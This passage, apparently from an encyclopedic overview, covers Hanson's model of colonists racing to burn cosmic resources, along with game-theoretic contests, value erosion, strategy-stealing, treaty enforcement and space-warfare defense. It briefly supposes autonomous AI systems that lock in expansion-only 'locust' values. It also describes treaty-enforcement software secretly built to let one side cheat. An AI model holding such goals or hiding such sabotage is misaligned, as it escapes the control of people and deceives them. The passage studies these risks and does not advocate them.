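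This is a strong argument that colonists with other values need not lose their share of the universe, but a weaker one about how much they would burn, since the Eudaimonians win their share by racing as hard as the Locusts do. They might even dismantle whole star systems to speed up the frontier slightly, if that left them with more in the end.

The incentive to burn weakens as the race nears its end. Colonists in the last galaxies have nowhere else to go, so they have no reason to burn those galaxies' resources on further expansion. This matters because volume grows with the cube of distance, so the outermost tenth of the journey contains 27 percent of the territory.

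The plan takes great foresight and self-control. Colonists must compete at full strength for billions of years and then stop when the chance of making a difference has become small. This patience should be easier to build into a machine than to find in a person, but someone still has to decide to build it in before the first launch. Error correction preserves whatever goals the probes start with, including those of the Locusts.

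### A contest for the next galaxy

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Dai that a very small share of resources would probably be enough to send enormous numbers of probes at close to maximum speed, so burning more would not help. Greenblatt was not very confident of this. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being useful, but answered that colonists could still gain by sending more ships, including warships and escorts, so his case for large losses doesn't depend on speed.

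Dai illustrated the point with a simple contest. Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Let c_A and c_B be the resources that they burn in the attempt (c here has nothing to do with the speed of light). Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort, so A ends up with

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

A should keep adding effort until another unit of it wins exactly one more unit of territory. This happens when c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1. B faces the same choice, so they make equal efforts, which gives c_A = c_B = 0.25.

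Each player burns half of what it holds and gets half of the second galaxy, finishing with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing and split the second galaxy, each would have finished with nearly 1. The contest destroys a quarter of the two galaxies and benefits neither player.

The result depends on the assumption that a player who doubles its effort also doubles its odds against its rival. Economists often use a more general rule, in which A's share is

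c_Aʳ / (c_Aʳ + c_Bʳ)

The number r measures how strongly extra effort affects the outcome. Solving the contest again gives c = r/4 for each player, if r is at most 2. The fraction of the two galaxies' combined resources that is lost is also r/4. Dai's version has r = 1, so the loss is 25 percent. With r = 0.04, the loss falls to 1 percent, and with r = 2, the players burn all of the first galaxy. The loss is under a millionth only if r is below 0.000004.

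Much of the disagreement is therefore about r, which the physics of speed does not determine. While both sides are below the maximum safe speed, a small lead could win everything, so r is high. Once they reach the maximum, r depends on how much an extra ship helps. If ships are like Sandberg's lottery tickets, each with the same chance of winning, r is 1, as in Dai's contest. If one probe is almost certain to arrive and can easily hold what it finds, sending a thousand more gains almost nothing, so r is close to zero.

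One participant in the discussion, who had looked into the problem over the previous year, used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources. They now put the probability at about 30 percent, because extra speed brings so little, a star's long-term energy is hard to use quickly, and one or two hops could cover the galaxy. They still think a contest fought with ever more ships might be very wasteful, and see no strong argument either way.

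Dai's contest also has only one round, with a prize as large as the galaxy already held. In a real expansion, the prize might be much larger. In an extreme case, each generation burns everything it holds to claim the next shell of territory, so only the outermost shell survives. If colonists cover the whole distance in two equal hops, that shell contains seven-eighths of the volume, and the race destroys one-eighth. If they need 100 equal hops, only 3 percent survives. The number of hops therefore affects the waste directly, as well as the strength of selection.

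In March 1998, Dai had asked whether competing regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

The extreme case also requires colonists to burn whole galaxies before the frontier has moved too far away to benefit. Starlight releases energy far too slowly for this. Dai suggests that colonists might feed stars into small black holes, which would convert the stars' mass into radiation. Patient colonists would want the same technology, because it would give them far more energy from a star than its light provides. A slow method would favor patient colonists, while a fast one would make the universe's resources both more valuable and easier to waste.

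## Arguments about competing AI systems and the loss of value

Dai and Greenblatt came to the subject of burning galaxies through an argument about AI. Much work on AI safety is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their owners want. Hanson's model suggests that alignment may not be enough. If several powers each control advanced AI that serves them perfectly, and they race for space, the frontier could still go to whichever power gives up the most for speed.

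In a multipolar future, several independent powers compete and none can set the rules for all. Well-behaved AI might start such a competition at a disadvantage. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that systems controlled by companies, armies or governments might never settle space, because the people in charge might not want to or might have no mandate for it. A rival without those limits could go ahead.

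### How competition wears values away

The term "value erosion" comes from Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020). Dafoe starts from the familiar worry that AI developers in a close race will cut corners on safety because caution slows them down. The same pressure applies to anything else that people value but that makes them less competitive. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In the long run, competition could favor countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values, even if no single AI takes over.

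Competition does not always erode values. Carmakers advertise safety, for example, because buyers will pay for it. Values erode when nobody with money or power rewards people for keeping them, and in Hanson's model colonists at the frontier are rewarded only for arriving first.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses a broader term, "evolutionary future," for a world that competition takes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and it amounts to value erosion only if it falls drastically short of what was possible.

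The modern world seems to leave more room for choice, but Assadi thinks this may be temporary, for a reason related to Hanson's assumption that technology is fixed. When technology changes quickly, no set of practices has time to drive out the others before conditions change again. If progress slows, selection can eliminate the less competitive practices. Assadi gives two examples of what might follow, Hanson's colonists and digital minds. Employers could copy digital minds and edit them to work better, and in an extreme case the minds might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

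Three things might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If it is unavoidable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Someone who put the first two probabilities at 50 percent and the last at 20 percent would get a lower bound of 5 percent, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first.

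### Racers who would rather stop

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every party worse off than some available agreement would. Carlsmith includes Hanson's race in this category, along with arms races. Everyone would prefer to go slower and keep more, but anyone who slows down alone falls behind. The solution is to coordinate, which may be hard, but nobody wants it to fail. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

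The second problem is a competitor with locust values, meaning one that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get a colonist to the next one 1 percent faster. A colonist who wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would hate to do this. So would a paperclip maximizer, the AI safety field's stock example of a machine with a pointless goal, because it needs the galaxy to make paperclips. These two could agree not to burn anything, but locusts would refuse.

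Hanson's scenario seems to belong under both headings. The first colonists might all prefer a slower race, and they could bargain their way out of it. But in his 1998 paper, Hanson expects that those at the leading edge will eventually "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge." After enough generations of selection, the colonists at the frontier would be very like locusts and would have no wish to leave the race.

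Carlsmith admits that the locust example is a bit of a cheat, since it imagines someone who wants, for its own sake, the very behavior that everyone hopes to avoid. A world of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, so there would be plenty of consciousness if every sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious. Hanson wrote in 2008 that frontier colonists could still find value and happiness in their hard lives. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks we should not simply let unlimited competition run, because it is plausible enough that the result would be terrible.

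### Copying the winner's strategy

In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so keep their share of influence. If a paperclip maximizer saves, invests and builds probes, a utilitarian can do the same and differ only in what it finally makes. The patient Eudaimonians in Carl Shulman's 2012 thought experiment are an example.

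Christiano's essay lists many ways the assumption could fail, and Carlsmith's talk gives several more. Some agents won't lie or steal, and some have fragile biological humans to protect. Agents that spend resources keeping their descendants' values from drifting, or that stop to think before launching, may lose to agents that don't.

Dai has a more general objection, that the assumption requires a fixed total for the players to divide. A small game shows what can happen without one. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and they value the outcomes as follows:

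| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and has a dangerous button. If A presses it, there is a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both players lose. A can instead surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

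A's best move depends on what B would do. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses, and A can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A presses first, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so A surrenders.

A could have copied B's strategy and had the chance to use it first. But A has more to lose from a disaster, because it would be fairly content with a world that B ran. If A cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, it would press the button. A surrenders whenever it values B's victory at more than 1.8. Neither player takes the risky action, and no other outcome would be better for both, but the more reckless player gets the outcome it prefers.

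Greenblatt replied that if alignment were almost completely solved, people who care about the very long run would mostly want long-run resources, so one side's gain would be roughly the other's loss. Greenblatt allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes state and destroys everything in its path. Dai offered Hanson's race as another exception. Greenblatt thought heavy burning of the commons was possible but pretty unlikely, partly because few of those negotiating would have strong locust values, which should make a deal easy to reach.

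Dai answered that easy negotiation does not justify the assumption. The players in the button game also reach an efficient outcome, but the one who can credibly threaten to ruin everything gets the better deal. Dai is right in theory, but how much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone in space would have a weapon like the button. A rival that can burn only its own resources has a much weaker threat.

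### Does expansion choose the values?

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalizes Hanson's argument. Some values favor expansion more than others, so the civilizations and AI systems that end up with the most territory will tend to hold the ones that favor it more. Buhler regards this as trivially true and asks how strong the effect is.

Selection can act between civilizations or within one. Buhler expects it to be much stronger within a civilization, where there is more to select among, unless someone locks in that civilization's values early. Suppose that an AI system stays under human control and helps two groups of its makers, one that wants to expand whatever the consequences and one that will expand only if it is safe. If the groups race separately, the first should win. If the cautious group joins the other's project to make it safer, its members slow the project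 down and gradually lose their positions in it.

One commenter thought both effects were weak, because selection needs many different agents competing over a long time, and the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grabby than average. Buhler replied that the race for space has not started, so we should not expect much selection yet. Another commenter noted that with good enough engines, slightly grabby and extremely grabby civilizations would both spread at nearly the speed of light. Sandberg's calculations support this objection, since they suggest that reaching high speeds takes few resources.

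Buhler accepts that Shulman's argument could also mean that selection has little effect, since patient colonists put off whatever would slow them down. But they can't put off acting on some scruples. A third commenter imagined that the only route to the most advanced technology might involve creating minds that suffer. Civilizations that refused to do this, however patient, would lose to those that were willing. If there were many routes, they could take another. This kind of selection would therefore depend on how many routes there are, which nobody knows yet.

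### Catching a runaway colonist

Someone would have to enforce an agreement even if every power wanted one. In March 1998, Dai asked Hanson how the model would change if colonists had enforceable property rights. Dai thought perfect rights should make things fairly simple, because people could divide up the stars before anyone left home and each owner could then expand at whatever pace suited it.

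Hanson thought the hardest part of enforcing property rights would be catching violators. Because the model's frontier already moves at top speed, property rights that had any effect would slow it down. Violators could then get ahead as "sooners," named after the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the land officially opened. The resources needed to catch a sooner grow roughly exponentially with its lead. With the danger assumed in the earlier worked example, every extra 100 light-years that a pursuer must fly without stopping multiplies the number of seeds it needs by about 20. An extra 200 light-years would take about 400 times as many, not counting the resources needed to fly faster.

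Dai suggested that law-abiding colonists could attack the violators' descendants wherever they met them. Hanson replied that the colonists would have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestry. Sooners who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care.

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson describes a "crucial era" for coordination that begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. An agreement has to be in place and enforced before growth at home slows and too many colonists with different aims are out of reach. Hanson thought that even one or two colonists determined to win no matter what they sacrificed might be enough to determine how colonists at the frontier behave after enough generations. An agreement might therefore fail even if it covered nearly everyone.

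Advanced AI might make it possible to enforce the agreement on board every seed, so that no enforcer would have to catch up with the colonists. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age and might be reset if their goals drift, and also discusses "treaty bots," machines that rivals would build together to enforce a deal.

The parties would still have to trust the treaty bot's design. Assadi recalls a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The software had to look innocent but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A treaty bot also wouldn't address the problem of someone launching a seed in secret.

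A single power that controlled every launch site could stop secret launches, but it would bring its own dangers. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no better country to look to and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. The single power would also have to last, since the race could start if it collapsed, even after a million years. Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously but still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

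Controlling launches is a narrower task than running the world, and agreements among several powers might be enough. But any system able to detect every secret launch would collect a great deal of information about what everyone was doing, and it would be hard to keep its operators from using that information for other purposes.

### If defenders have the advantage

Locusts would be less dangerous if they could not take what others already held. In 2008, Hanson assumed that a settled oasis could defend itself. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out whether a whole galaxy could defend itself, in an essay that Rob Wiblin later presented for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

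Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each belongs to a civilization that can use the energy of all its stars and has nothing important left to invent. Lasers would strike without warning, but the information used to aim them would be 5 million years old when the beam arrived. Stars would be easy to hit, but habitats that changed their orbits at random would be almost impossible to hit. Fast projectiles could steer toward such targets. But even at 90 percent of the speed of light, they could give an alert defender 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, which would reveal their approach for thousands of years.

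Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could hope to gain. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, accepts this conclusion but disputes some of the physics. Millidge's lasers use mirrors thousands of kilometers across. By the standard formula for how light spreads, an array would have to be about 100 million kilometers across to hit a spot a few hundred kilometers wide in Andromeda with near-infrared light. A galactic civilization might be able to build one, but the larger size makes attacks harder, which favors the defender.

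The defenders' advantage shrinks at shorter range. Between neighboring stars, where Hanson's colonists mostly compete, the attacker's information is only years or centuries old, and Millidge thinks defenders would have just a small edge. To be safe at any distance, defenders also have to give up efficient structures around stars and scatter into small habitats that take longer to communicate with each other.

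A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 percent chance that space is defense-dominant, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value on average. That conclusion assumes that locusts do almost no damage if defenders have the advantage. But a defensive advantage protects only places that someone already holds, and it makes the race for unclaimed places more important because whoever arrives first can keep them.

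Wiblin reaches much the same conclusion about the race, writing that a relatively brief settlement phase would decide almost everything. He also expects little waste of resources in the long run, because conquest isn't worthwhile. That is a good reason to expect little waste from wars after settlement, but it doesn't apply to the resources colonists burn in the race to arrive first.

If defenders have the advantage, the locusts' final share depends on whether burning more resources gets them to new territory sooner. If patient colonists can keep pace, locusts get only about the share they started with. Otherwise, locusts could take most of the unclaimed universe, and removing them afterward would take more resources than anyone could spare. Someone who expects this second outcome should not count a defensive advantage as a way to avoid an evolutionary future. With the illustrative numbers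 used earlier, excluding it would raise the lower bound from 5 to 25 percent.

If attackers have the advantage, settled places are in danger too. Carlsmith points out that neighbors would have to arm themselves against the locusts, who would be glad to join an arms race and would not sign a treaty to end it. But a strong coalition could destroy a small group of locusts before it grew, so early policing would be easier than in a universe that favors defenders.

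Vacuum decay, the closest thing in this debate to a physical version of Dai's button, would be a danger in either case. The commenter who favored defense thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that someone could cause it deliberately, and treated it as a separate problem because causing it would gain nobody any resources. If a small group could do it, the others would need to police every region where such a group might settle.
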